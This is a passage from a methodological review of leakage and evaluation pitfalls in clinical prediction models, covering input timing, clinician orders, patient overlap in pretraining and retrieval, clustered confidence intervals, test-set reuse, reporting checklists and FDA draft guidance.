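The AUROC of 0.976 does not show how much the codes inflate a typical model's performance. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or a broken hip, describe conditions that doctors knew about at admission, so they would predict some deaths legitimately. Ramadan and colleagues did not test these codes separately from the rest, or measure how much the codes add to a model that already has vital signs.

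To see how common the practice is, they ranked prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV by citations per year and went down the list until they had 50 for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an event during the same stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The 37 studies' scores are probably not all inflated by the same amount, since a study that used only codes for chronic diseases would gain less than one that included the code for brain death. The survey covers only frequently cited work on two public databases, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is in studies of private hospital data.

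A single column can cause the same problem. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, report a leak in their own earlier work. Their model predicts, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. The earlier version's inputs included the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows at 48 hours and which tends to be longer for patients who die. Testing the model at other hospitals would not have exposed the leak, because their records also contain the length of stay. The corrected version differs in several other ways, so comparing the two would not show how much the leak had improved the earlier version's results.

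### When does each input become available?

Developers often follow a "no time machine" rule, which forbids using information from after the index time. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that this rule is too simple and that developers should consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. Developers can ask how often the model will run, at what point it uses data from the record, and for which patients a prediction is still useful.

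The table applies these questions to an invented patient who enters hospital on Monday at 18:00 and goes home on Friday.

| Input | Monday 18:00, at admission | Tuesday 06:00, on the ward | Two weeks after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | available | available | available |
| Final codes from a stay last year | available | available | available |
| Blood culture ordered on Monday at 22:00 | not yet | available | available |
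| Potassium sampled on Tuesday at 05:40, result stored at 06:35 | not yet | not yet | available |
| Length of this stay | not yet | not yet | available |
| Diagnosis codes for this stay | not yet | not yet | available once coding is complete |

A patient's total length of stay is known only at discharge, so it leaks information into a prediction of death made while the patient is still in hospital. But a service that telephones patients two weeks after discharge to prevent readmission can use it, along with the codes assigned after discharge if they are ready by then. The service has to train its model only on information available at the time of the call, and patients who have already been readmitted no longer need a prediction.

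Hospitals also flag each code to show whether the condition was present at admission. Keeping only the codes flagged as present can still give the model information that clinicians lacked at admission. Ramadan and colleagues point out that staff assign the flag after the code itself, and a condition can be present at admission without anyone knowing about it. Codes from earlier stays are safer if the hospital did not change them later in a dispute with an insurer.

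### Checking the recording time

Some databases store two times for each result. In MIMIC-IV's laboratory table, *charttime* is usually when staff took the sample, and *storetime* is when the result became available to them, often much later, according to MIMIC's *labevents* page. Vital signs can have a similar gap. According to MIMIC's *Time types* page, a measurement recorded at 04:23 often appears under 04:00, a habit that dates from paper charts with one block per hour.

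Suppose a model runs every hour on the hour, and the laboratory needs 55 minutes for each sample. A result can be back by the next run only if staff took the sample in the first five minutes of the hour. If the developers select results by sampling time, about 11 in 12 results reach the model one run too early. An hour may matter little for a 12-month prediction, but a lot for a model that predicts sepsis within six hours. The error is larger for slow tests. Bacteria in a blood culture can take a day or more to grow, so a positive result filed under Monday may not have been known until Wednesday.

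Developers can check a feature for leakage by building the test inputs twice for the same index times, once using event times and once using storage times. They then count how many examinations differ and score the model on both versions. If the score is lower with storage times, the model was relying on results that had not yet arrived. The training inputs should also use storage times, because a model trained on results before they arrive learns to depend on them.

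Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time each input was stored in the system, and publishing a short statement of each variable's source and timing. A nurse may enter a blood pressure two hours after measuring it, when the doctor at the bedside has already acted on it. But the model can use only what is in the system, so the later time is still the right one for the test.

Even with storage times, a test can use a number that nobody had seen at the index time, because a laboratory may correct a value and the database may keep only the correction. Some inputs, such as the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, have no recorded time, so Uddin and colleagues excluded them. Another useful check is to train a small model on one group of inputs at a time, as Ramadan and colleagues did with codes. A group that should be only moderately informative but predicts death almost perfectly deserves a closer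 look.

*Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) gives written rules for what its models can use. The models read signals recorded before the prediction time, and the researchers exclude later treatments, final diagnoses and the length of stay. For each example, they record the data version, the patient's side of the split, the prediction time, and the input and outcome periods, so that others can reproduce the test. They also use clinical history charted before the prediction time to decide which patients are eligible. If "charted" refers to the time a sample was taken, as in MIMIC's laboratory table, this rule could let in a result that was not yet back. The effect would probably be small, since this history decides only eligibility.

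### Notes and orders that reveal a decision

Doctors often write down a plan before they carry it out. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) discusses how this affects models that predict, for example, when a patient will leave hospital. Filtering notes by time, dropping discharge summaries and deleting obvious words all help, but a note from the previous evening may still say that the patient is ready to go home. Using that note is not leakage as defined here, because it exists at the index time, but the prediction only repeats what the staff have already decided.

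Notes written shortly before a death can be even more revealing. They may mention a family meeting or a move to comfort care, which staff often arrange because they expect the patient to die. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends checking that staff wrote each note before the index time, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. A ward could not apply the second rule, because staff don't know in advance when a stay will end, but it is reasonable as an extra analysis. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model depends on the final notes. It would not prove that the original score was wrong, because the final day is also when a model's warning could be most relevant.

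Orders raise a similar problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order blood cultures and a lactate test, start antibiotics and ask for more frequent checks. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* treats information about started treatment as a subtle form of leakage. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) treat it as a problem separate from leakage. They argue that an order already visible when the model runs is a valid input, but that a good score based on it does not show that the model can detect illness before the doctor does.

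Whether an evaluation should include staff's orders depends on how the model will be used. If staff will use it to decide which patients with suspected sepsis need intensive care, the orders will be available and the evaluation should include them. If the model is meant to warn staff about patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, those orders will not exist, and an evaluation that includes them overstates what the model can do. It would also overstate performance in a hospital where staff order fewer tests.

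Orders and other staff activity can contain a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity came close to the published performance of models that used full records. When researchers evaluated an early sepsis model only up to the first sign of planned treatment, its AUROC fell to about chance.

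Even with a doctor's orders deleted, the inputs can still reflect the doctor's suspicion. Staff take more measurements from patients who worry them, so the number of blood pressure readings carries some of the same information, as Hendel's measurement counts and time in intensive care did for sepsis. Suspicion can also affect the labels. If the definition of an infection uses the first antibiotic dose, the infection's recorded time depends on when a doctor decided to treat.

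### Testing a model before anyone suspects illness

Yang and colleagues propose that developers choose in advance a *recognition proxy*, an observable sign that staff have recognized the problem, such as the first note that mentions a suspicion, the first relevant test order or the first treatment. Developers would then score only the predictions made before that sign.

Each proxy has a weakness. Notes are closest to the doctor's thinking, but staff may write them late or not at all. Test orders have clear times, but some are for routine screening. Treatment is well defined but usually comes late, so a test that uses it as the cutoff may include data from hours when doctors were already worried. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible proxies, though even the earliest one shows only when someone recorded something.

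Predictions made before the first order come from a different mix of patients, and fewer of them may be positive, so the fall in AUROC doesn't measure how much the orders contributed. It would be fairer to train a second model without orders or measurement counts and score both models on the same examinations, though other inputs could still reflect a doctor's suspicion.

Some developers make a stronger claim, that their model recognizes a change in a patient's condition before the staff do. Testing this requires independently establishing when the change became recognizable. In an example from Yang and colleagues, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery. They see only what was available at 06:00, such as laboratory results and the amount of fluid from the surgical drain, and judge whether each patient has departed from the expected recovery. They don't know who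 later developed a complication, and a patient who recovers without treatment can still count as having departed from the expected recovery.

Suppose reviewers judge a patient's recovery every six hours and find it normal at 06:00 and abnormal at 12:00, so the change became recognizable between those times. A doctor wrote "monitor drain output" at 14:00 and ordered a scan at 20:00. The table shows how to interpret the model's first alert with each proxy.

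| First alert | Scan order as proxy (20:00) | Note as proxy (14:00) |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00 | prediction before the change was recognizable | prediction before the change was recognizable |
| 09:00 | order of events unclear | order of events unclear |
| 15:00 | recognition 5 hours before staff | 1 hour after staff |
| 21:00 | 1 hour after staff | 7 hours after staff |

The alert at 15:00 came five hours before the scan order but one hour after the doctor started watching the drain. A developer who reports only the scan order as the proxy could present the model as ahead of the staff.

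Developers can also use the reviewers' judgments to check whether the model identifies such changes at all. They compare the model's outputs with those judgments for all reviewed patients, including those without complications, and count the false alerts per day of monitoring. Without this check, a model that raises an alert for everyone would appear to give early warning in every case. Developers should also collect the data while the model runs without showing its alerts to staff, because seeing an alert can prompt staff to write the note or place the order.

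Yang and colleagues' argument is persuasive for models sold as early warning systems, but they analyzed no data of their own. Expert review of many moments in many patients is expensive, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as abnormal. For a model that only has to predict a later event, Yang and colleagues ask only for a score on examinations before the proxy, without a panel of reviewers.

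### Pretraining on the test patients' records

Many recent models learn in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns general patterns from a large archive, for example by predicting the next entry in each patient's record. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further for a particular task, such as predicting a diagnosis within 12 months. Pretraining needs no separate labels, so developers may be tempted to use all the hospital's data and split it only before fine-tuning.

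In the invented clinic, pretraining on all records to the end of 2025 would undo the split. Patient B visited in June 2024, after the cut of 1 January 2024, and received the diagnosis in March 2025. During pretraining, the model would be trained to predict the entries that follow B's June 2024 visit, including the diagnosis. The later test would then require almost the same prediction, and keeping B out of the fine-tuning data would not prevent this leak.

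Pretraining has to use the same cutoff date as the rest of the training. It does not need an embargo if the model only predicts the next entry, because every entry up to the cutoff is already known by then. Fine-tuning still needs an embargo. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs on new patients must also exclude the test patients' earlier records from the pretraining data.

Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, used a temporal split for an early model of this kind. They had records of 3.4 million patients from two Stanford hospitals. They trained on data up to the end of 2015, tuned on data from January to 1 July 2016, and tested on data from August 2016 to August 2017. The same patient could appear in all three sets. They argued that this was acceptable because the prediction times did not overlap and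 a split by time gives a better estimate of real performance. They left July 2016 unused, which was long enough for the 30-day readmission outcomes from the tuning period to be known before the test period began.

The timeline model in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* was also evaluated with a temporal split that did not exclude returning patients. Its developers at the University of Tokyo tested the pretrained model on 195 COVID-19 admissions of 191 patients from 2023. They raised each patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein in the record and had the model generate the next seven days 256 times. With higher creatinine, the simulated patients died more often and received less remdesivir, an antiviral drug that doctors were advised to use cautiously in people with poor kidney function.

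The researchers included patients who were also in the training data because there were few deaths and other events to study. They argue that the altered values made the simulated courses different from anything the model had seen. This is only partly convincing, because raising one creatinine value leaves the rest of a returning patient's history unchanged, and the model may have trained on that history. Their stronger defence is that no record from 2023 entered the training data. The study reports no AUROC or similar score that the overlap could have inflated, but it also gives no separate results for new patients.

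The model's published losses at the end of training give a rough guide to how much it memorized. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next entry, was 2.564 on the training patients and 2.640 on the validation patients, who were not in the training data. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct entry about 8% more probability on average for patients it had trained on. This difference is small, but an average over hundreds of millions of entries can hide strong memorization of a few unusual patients, and developers often measure training loss under conditions that inflate it.

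Overlap between training and test data is harder to notice when the data are public. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess and overlap from 2008 to 2012. If one team pretrains a model on MIMIC-III and another tests it on MIMIC-IV, some of the test stays may have been in the training data. A commercial model's training data may also include public reports, and its developer may not publish a full list.

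### Retrieving another record of the same patient

A model can also receive a patient's other records during the test. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for material similar to the current case and gives it to the model along with the question. The collection may include other records from the same patient, even if the model never trained on that patient's data.

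*TEMMED-BENCH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind built from public chest X-rays. Each item has two X-rays of one patient from different visits and a report of what changed between them. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 of the 18,144 items for the test and used the other 17,144 as the collection to search. The main task has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether fluid around the lung has increased. For each question, the software searches the collection for the item whose earlier and later X-rays look most like the patient's own. Because Zhang and colleagues split the data by item, the same patient can be in both the test and the collection. The best match came from the same patient in 185 of the 2,000 questions (9.25%).

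Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic for the search to return a patient's other visits, since a doctor would want to see them. They also reran two models after removing all items from the same patient from the search. The table shows accuracy when the models received the retrieved X-rays as well as the report.

| Model | No retrieval | Same patient allowed | Same patient excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
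| HealthGPT | 46.30% | 69.90% | 69.25% |
| GPT-4o | 51.65% | 64.85% | 64.60% |

Retrieval improved HealthGPT by 23.6 points, and excluding the same patient from retrieval reduced that gain by only 0.65 points. With only the reports, the exclusion lowered the score by 0.20 points for HealthGPT and 0.05 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop is so small because two visits by one patient may look alike while the changes between visits differ. Their ablation supports the conclusion that patient overlap did not create the benefit of retrieval.

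A fall of 0.65 points is 13 questions out of 2,000. If only the 185 questions with a same-patient match changed, accuracy on those questions fell by about 7 points. In a clinic where half of the searches found the same patient, the same effect would add roughly 3.5 points to overall accuracy. The ablation covers two of the 12 models in the main comparison and cannot show whether a model had seen these public reports in training. GPT-4o's accuracy without retrieval was close to the 50% expected from guessing, which gives little sign that it had memorized the answers.

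The argument about realism applies only to a patient's earlier visits, because a doctor cannot look at later ones. A random split can put either in the collection. Suppose a patient has X-rays in March, May and July. If the comparison of March with May is in the test, the comparison of May with July may be in the collection, and its report would describe what happened after the test visit. In these cases, the instructions to the models also wrongly stated that the new X-rays came from another patient.

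The models may not have needed the test images much. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's own X-rays and supplied only the retrieved material, HealthGPT answered 68.40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 69.55%, which was better than GPT-4o did with the images. Excluding the same patient from retrieval changed little, so most of the useful information must have come from other patients with similar X-rays.

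Copying is therefore a necessary baseline for retrieval, as it is for returning patients. Zhang and colleagues submitted the best-matching report unchanged as the answer to a report-writing task. On two older benchmarks, this did better than a model trained for the task, with average text-overlap scores of 30.0 against 29.8 on one and 23.8 against 18.7 on the other. On their own benchmark, copying scored lower than the trained model, 23.5 against 26.4.

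If a model searches hospital records, the search should cover only those stored before the index time of each test examination, as in clinical use. Developers can run the search with and without the patient's own earlier records. A hospital that will search its own archive should rely mainly on the result with those records, while a hospital that buys the system and starts with an empty archive should use the result without them.

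## How should results be calculated and reported when patients have several examinations?

When patients have more than one examination, developers can count the results in several ways, and the same predictions can produce very different scores. The usual formulas for uncertainty also fail, because they treat every examination as if it came from a different patient.

### Counting examinations, events or patients

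A score per examination measures how often the model is right when it runs. This suits a decision that doctors make afresh at each examination, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. A score per event measures how many episodes of illness the model catches, which is mostly what staff on a ward with a sepsis alarm need to know. A score per patient measures how many people the model classifies correctly over a whole stay or several years of visits.

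Suppose a model flags all three positive examinations in the invented clinic, plus two negative ones, A's from June 2022 and D's from June 2024. Per examination, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 75%, because it wrongly flags two of the eight negatives. Per patient, it flags A, B and D, who all received the diagnosis, and does not flag C or E, so both measures are 100%. The per-patient results don't show the two flags that came more than a year before the diagnosis, which the clinic needs to know about if every flag leads to a biopsy.

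Böhnke, Zapf and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test accuracy in longitudinal study settings*, measured how much the choice matters. Their main example was software that uses fixed rules to detect systemic inflammatory response syndrome, a body-wide inflammation, in 36 children in intensive care in Hannover. They compared its output with the doctors' diagnoses over 10,233 hours and scored it per minute, hour, day and episode, where an episode is an unbroken period of illness or health according to the doctors. Under a strict rule, one wrong minute made the whole episode wrong. Under a tolerant rule, the software could start or stop one time unit early or late, and an episode counted as correct if at least 85% of it was correct. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

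| What counts as one case | Per minute | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time point | 84.8%, 97.6% | 85.4%, 97.5% | 93.6%, 94.4% |
| Each episode, strict rule | 43.5%, 68.1% | 54.3%, 72.0% | 86.4%, 82.5% |
| Each episode, tolerant rule | 71.7%, 96.7% | 73.9%, 97.6% | 93.2%, 90.5% |

The strict rule counts a detection that starts two minutes late as a missed episode, which is harsher than ward staff would be. Counting minutes instead lets long episodes dominate the score. The longest episode lasted 10,959 minutes, more than a week, and accounted for 11% of all minutes of illness. Detecting it raised sensitivity as much as detecting eight episodes of median length.

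Large time units hide late detections, since an alert hours late can still fall on the right day. In a second data set, on epileptic seizures, sensitivity was 80.5% when calculated per minute and 98.7% when calculated per day. Böhnke and colleagues simulated the seizure detector by altering the recordings, so only the comparison between time units is informative.

When the researchers gave each child a single result, sensitivity was 100% and specificity 77.8%. The exact figures are doubtful because the published counts for this version add up to 48 patients instead of 36. Higher sensitivity and lower specificity are still what one would expect from scoring per patient, since over a long stay the software has many chances to flag a child, whether sick or healthy. A score per patient therefore needs a rule about when an alert counts. Without one, an alert on day 2 counts as a success for a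 patient who develops sepsis on day 9.

Böhnke and colleagues recommend choosing the level and the time unit before the analysis, based on how long the illness lasts, and reporting more than one if in doubt. This is good advice because a developer who chose them afterwards could report almost any sensitivity between 43.5% and 100% for the same software.

### False alerts over a whole stay

A small error rate per hour can add up to a large one per patient. Suppose a model has a specificity of 98%, so it raises a false alert in 2% of the hours when nothing is wrong. If the hours are independent, the chance that a patient has no false alerts in 72 such hours is 0.98⁷², or 23%. The chance of at least one false alert is therefore 77%.

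A patient's hours are not independent, however. A patient with an unusually fast heartbeat may trigger the model several hours in a row, and then fewer patients account for the same number of false alerts. The table compares three patterns, all with a specificity of 98% per hour. For the last column, suppose that 5 of 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 4 of them.

| Pattern of false alerts | Patients with at least one in 72 hours | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis |
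|---|---|---|
| Independent hours | 77% | 5% |
| Runs of six hours | about 23% | about 16% |
| Every hour, in the same 2% of patients | 2% | 68% |

These three models have the same specificity per hour and the same expected number of false-alert hours, 1.44 per patient over three days, or almost 10 a day on a ward with 20 beds. A nurse would still find them very different to work with. Developers should therefore report the number of false alerts per day of monitoring and the share of patients who receive at least one, along with specificity per hour. If the ward's software silences repeat alerts for some hours, the test should apply the same rule.

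### How much information do repeated examinations carry?

Four examinations of one patient give less information about a model than single examinations of four patients, because the model tends to be right or wrong on the same people each time. For a proportion, such as sensitivity or accuracy, the *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of examinations per patient and *ρ* is the within-patient correlation. Here, *ρ* describes how alike a patient's examinations are in whether the model gets them right. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the next, and 1 if the model is always right or always wrong on a given patient.

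If a test set has 1,000 examinations from 250 patients, four each, and the within-patient correlation is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The data are then equivalent to 1,000/2.8, or about 357, independent examinations. If the measured accuracy is 80%, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 percentage points, but the correct interval is about ±4.1 points.

Collecting more examinations of the same people helps little. Ten examinations for each of the 250 patients would bring the total to 2,500 but raise the effective number only from 357 to 391. More examinations of these patients could never raise it above 250/0.6, or 417. Adding 100 new patients with four examinations each would raise it to 500.

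The loss is larger when some patients have more examinations than others. If half of the 250 patients have one examination and the other half have seven, the total is still 1,000. But *m* in the formula must then be the number of examinations per patient averaged over examinations, not over patients, which gives 6.25 instead of 4. The design effect becomes 4.15 and the effective number falls to about 241.

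Minute-by-minute monitoring is an extreme case. For the children in Hannover, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity per minute was 84.6% to 85.0% when Böhnke and colleagues treated every minute as independent, and 76.1% to 90.7% when they accounted for the clustering. Roughly 90 independent minutes would be expected to give an interval that wide, although the data held 99,367 minutes of illness.

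### The cluster bootstrap

The design effect needs an estimate of *ρ* and does not apply directly to the AUROC. The *cluster bootstrap* avoids both problems. It imitates the drawing of a new test set by resampling whole patients:

1. List the patients in the test set, each with all of their scored examinations.
2. Draw patients at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing, until there are as many as in the original set. Some patients will appear twice or more, and a little over a third will not appear at all.
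3. Take all the examinations of every drawn patient. A patient who appears twice contributes them twice.
4. Calculate the score on this new set in exactly the same way as the original score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the limits of the 95% confidence interval.

To compare two models, developers should score both on the same resampled patients in each draw and use the distribution of the difference in scores. The model stays fixed, so the interval shows how much the score depends on which patients were in the test, not how much it would change if the developers retrained the model. If the claim is about new hospitals, developers should resample hospitals.

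The bootstrap becomes unreliable when very few patients have the disease. The invented clinic's test period includes four patients, and only B and D have a positive examination. One bootstrap draw in 16 would contain neither of them, so its sensitivity and AUROC could not be calculated. No method can produce a trustworthy interval from two positive patients, so the developers should report the result as a description of those cases.

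Published confidence intervals can become much wider when the calculation accounts for which frames come from the same video. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, recalculated confidence intervals for models that analyze videos of operations. They compared a bootstrap that draws single frames with one that draws videos first and then frames within each video. For models that outline surgical instruments, tested on 2,231 frames from ten videos, the second method made the intervals a little more than twice as wide. For models that name the instrument, the action and the tissue involved, tested on 3,946 frames from 45 videos, it made them 7 to 13 times as wide, depending on the measure.

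For one of those measures, the share of frames in which the right answer was among the model's five best guesses, the interval became 7.2 times as wide. Since an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, the 3,946 frames gave only as much information as about 76 independent ones. With about 88 frames per video, that implies a within-video correlation of nearly 0.6, if the videos were of similar length.

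### When should every patient count equally?

Suppose one patient has 20 examinations and ten other patients have one each. A model gets 19 of the first patient's examinations right and five of the other ten. Its accuracy over all examinations is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Averaging the 11 patients' individual accuracies gives 54%.

Both figures are correct. The 80% estimates how often the model will be right on a random day in a clinic that keeps seeing patients at these rates, so it suits a hospital planning for workload. The 54% estimates how well the model works for a randomly chosen patient. Weighting patients equally is right when the claim is about patients, or when the number of examinations depends on something that will not carry over to clinical use, such as the length of a recording or the contents of an archive. Reinke and colleagues warn that simple averages over video frames give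 long operations too much weight and can hide poor results in shorter, possibly riskier ones.

Patients with many examinations are often sicker, and the model may do better or worse on them. If weighting patients equally and weighting examinations equally give clearly different results, developers should report both and find out which patients cause the difference. To calculate sensitivity with equal weight per patient, they calculate it for each patient's positive examinations and then average across patients, leaving out those with no positive examinations. With either weighting, they still need the cluster bootstrap for the confidence interval.

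### Looking at the test set more than once

Every interval described so far assumes that the developers scored one finished model once. If they score 50 versions and report the best, that version scored highest partly because its errors happened not to show up in this particular set of patients.

The expected size of this effect depends on the standard error, which clustering increases. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best score among them on 1,000 independent examinations would average about 83%. On the 1,000 examinations from 250 patients, which carry as much information as 357 independent ones, it would average nearly 85%. Baygin and colleagues treat a score that developers use to choose between models as a selection criterion, and would reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in development.

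The risk grows when developers use earlier test results to build the next model. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error in the scores of *k* models on *n* test cases is of the order of √(log *k*/*n*) if the developers chose the models without looking at the test data. If they adapt to the results, it can reach √(*k*/*n*), which is about 3.6 times as large for 50 models. A simple way to produce this larger error is to score many models that guess at random, keep those that did slightly better than chance on the test set, and combine them by voting. Voting combines their small chance gains into a larger one on the test set, but the combined model still does no better than chance on new patients.

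Real developers rarely do anything this extreme. The same paper cites evidence that popular benchmarks have remained useful after years of reuse, and it argues that this is partly because the models tested on them are similar. Similar models make similar errors, so testing 50 of them gives fewer than 50 independent chances for one to score well by luck. This is less reassuring in medicine, where test sets are often small and come from even fewer independent patients.

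Recalculating the uncertainty does not correct a score that is too high because the same data were used to choose and test a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst used the held-out data to check which individual variables were related to the label, built a classifier from them, and tested it on the same data. The score was too high, and the paper points out that cross-validation or the bootstrap would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used for both choosing and testing. The paper proposes a "reusable holdout", which the analyst can query only through a program. The program answers each query from the training data unless the two sets clearly disagree, in which case it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. The noise makes results less precise, which is a problem for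 clinical test sets with few positive patients because their estimates are already imprecise.

To lock a test set, the developers fix the list of patients, the index times, the labels, the unit of scoring and the weights, and write down the analysis plan. They also freeze the model and its threshold. Someone else then keeps the data, runs the model once and reports the result whatever it is. The test set is no longer locked if anyone uses it to choose a threshold, drops awkward examinations after seeing the errors, or switches from a score per patient to a score per event. The lock has to cover patients as well as files, since a locked patient's next scan may otherwise enter the training data of the next version.

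A hospital that keeps examining patients can replace a used test set with examinations from a later period. A hospital that can't do this should at least report how many models it has scored on the old test set.

### What reporting standards cover

The main checklists require most of the information that a reader needs to judge a split, but they were written mainly with one record per person in mind. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items. Several of them bear on repeated examinations:

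- the dates on which recruitment began and ended, and the end of follow-up
- the eligibility criteria
- the outcome and its time horizon
- when and how each input was measured
- how the developers divided the data
- any differences between the development and the test data in setting, eligibility, outcome or inputs
- the flow of participants, with the numbers who did and did not have the outcome

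Another item covers differences in performance between clusters, but its examples are hospitals and countries, not patients with several visits. For clustered data, Collins and colleagues refer readers to TRIPOD-Cluster. Its explanatory paper, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, calls for reporting the numbers of clusters and participants at each step from the original data to the analysis. The checklist also tells researchers to say if they did not account for clustering.

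PROBAST+AI, the checklist for judging such studies, has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. The testing questions cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis, and an answer of "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias in that area. The predictor questions include whether each input is available at the time of intended use, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that used the checklist. Leakage comes under analysis.

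CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, has the most direct item on data splits. It requires researchers to state the level at which they split the data, such as image, examination, patient or institution. If they split by image, one patient's scans may be on both sides of the split.

A study could follow TRIPOD+AI and still leave out how many examinations each patient had. One or two extra sentences would be enough to report this, such as these for the invented clinic's test period: "The test set has seven examinations of four patients, two of whom also have examinations in the training data. Five examinations have a known label, and two of these, from different patients, are positive." A larger study should also report the median and maximum number of examinations per patient, the unit of scoring, the weights and the number of times the developers had used the test set.

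### What the US regulator expects

Companies that want to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States generally have to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of its performance. The agency described the evidence it would like to see in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft is non-binding and is marked "Not for implementation".

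When test data include several observations per patient, the FDA advises calculating confidence intervals that account for the correlation within patients, for example with the bootstrap or analytic methods for clustered data. It also advises that the description of the test data in the device's labelling cover repeated measurements.

The FDA's draft has stricter expectations for the independence of test data than the reporting checklists do. It says companies should keep the test data sequestered from development and should generally collect them from different clinical sites. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, so later data from the hospital that supplied the training data would not normally be enough. The agency also expects companies to fix the analysis in advance, not to adjust the model in response to the test results, and to justify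 any repeated tests.

The draft also covers selection by the device itself. Some devices have a quality check that rejects poor images, which may be the hard cases. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts all rejected images as errors. Suppose a test set has 100 positive examinations, and the device rejects 10 of them and flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% on the images it accepts but 81% in the worst case. When patients have several examinations, it also matters whether the rejections are spread evenly across patients or concentrated in the same people, who would then never get a result.

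The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, for documents it publishes if resources permit. On 1 October 2026 it made the final version a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

FDA's separate final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers plans in which a company describes in advance how it will change a model after approval. A company that retrains regularly under such a plan will test many versions, so it needs either a supply of new test patients or a strict limit on how often it reuses the old ones.

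### What surgical AI studies report

Published work often falls well short of these standards. Reinke and colleagues reviewed the 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the leading conference on computing in medical imaging and surgery. Three-quarters used video, in which thousands of neighbouring frames come from one patient.

| Finding | Share of the 2023 papers |
|---|---|
| Stated that the test set was untouched | 47% |
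| Unclear whether it was | 37% |
| Unclear how the researchers combined results into a score | 66% |
| Did not fully report the size of the data | 59% |
| Accounted for dependence, among studies with data grouped by patient or similar | 5% |

That 5% is at most two of the 46 papers, and only one paper reported confidence intervals. The median test set had 22 videos. With a within-video correlation of 0.6, as in the example above, 22 videos provide at most as much information as about 37 independent frames. An accuracy of 80% would then have an interval of about ±13 points, however many frames the researchers scored. That interval would be too wide to detect most differences between competing models.

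Reinke and colleagues also screened 89 papers from the 2025 meeting and found little change, except that the share describing the test set unclearly rose from 37% to 74%. They used a simplified procedure for the later papers, which may explain part of the rise.

Single averages also hide failures. Reinke and colleagues scored results from a competition in outlining surgical instruments separately under difficult conditions. They used the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the true outline to 1 for a perfect match. In frames where instruments crossed, the models' median score was 0.34 lower than over all frames, and one model's score was 0.52 lower.

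The audit covers one conference, where many papers present a new technique without claiming it is ready for the operating room. Such papers may need less evidence than a product does. But researchers also use conference papers to decide which methods to develop further, and a ranking based on a few dozen patients is weak evidence for that decision. Similar omissions occur outside surgery. Most of the health papers that Zhou and colleagues checked for a 2022 conference had ignored time when splitting their data.

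## How well do retrospective scores predict performance in clinical use?

A *retrospective* score comes from old records, while a *prospective* score comes from predictions on patients as they arrive. Few researchers publish both for the same model. Among models with both scores, some did about as well in use as on old records, and others did much worse.

A hospital can get a prospective score without affecting anyone's care by running a *silent trial*, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but staff do not see the predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial of a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, how long such a trial has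 to run depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 2% of them have the outcome within 60 days, collecting 100 positives takes five months of admissions, plus another two months before the labels for the last admissions are known.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC, predictive values and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition.

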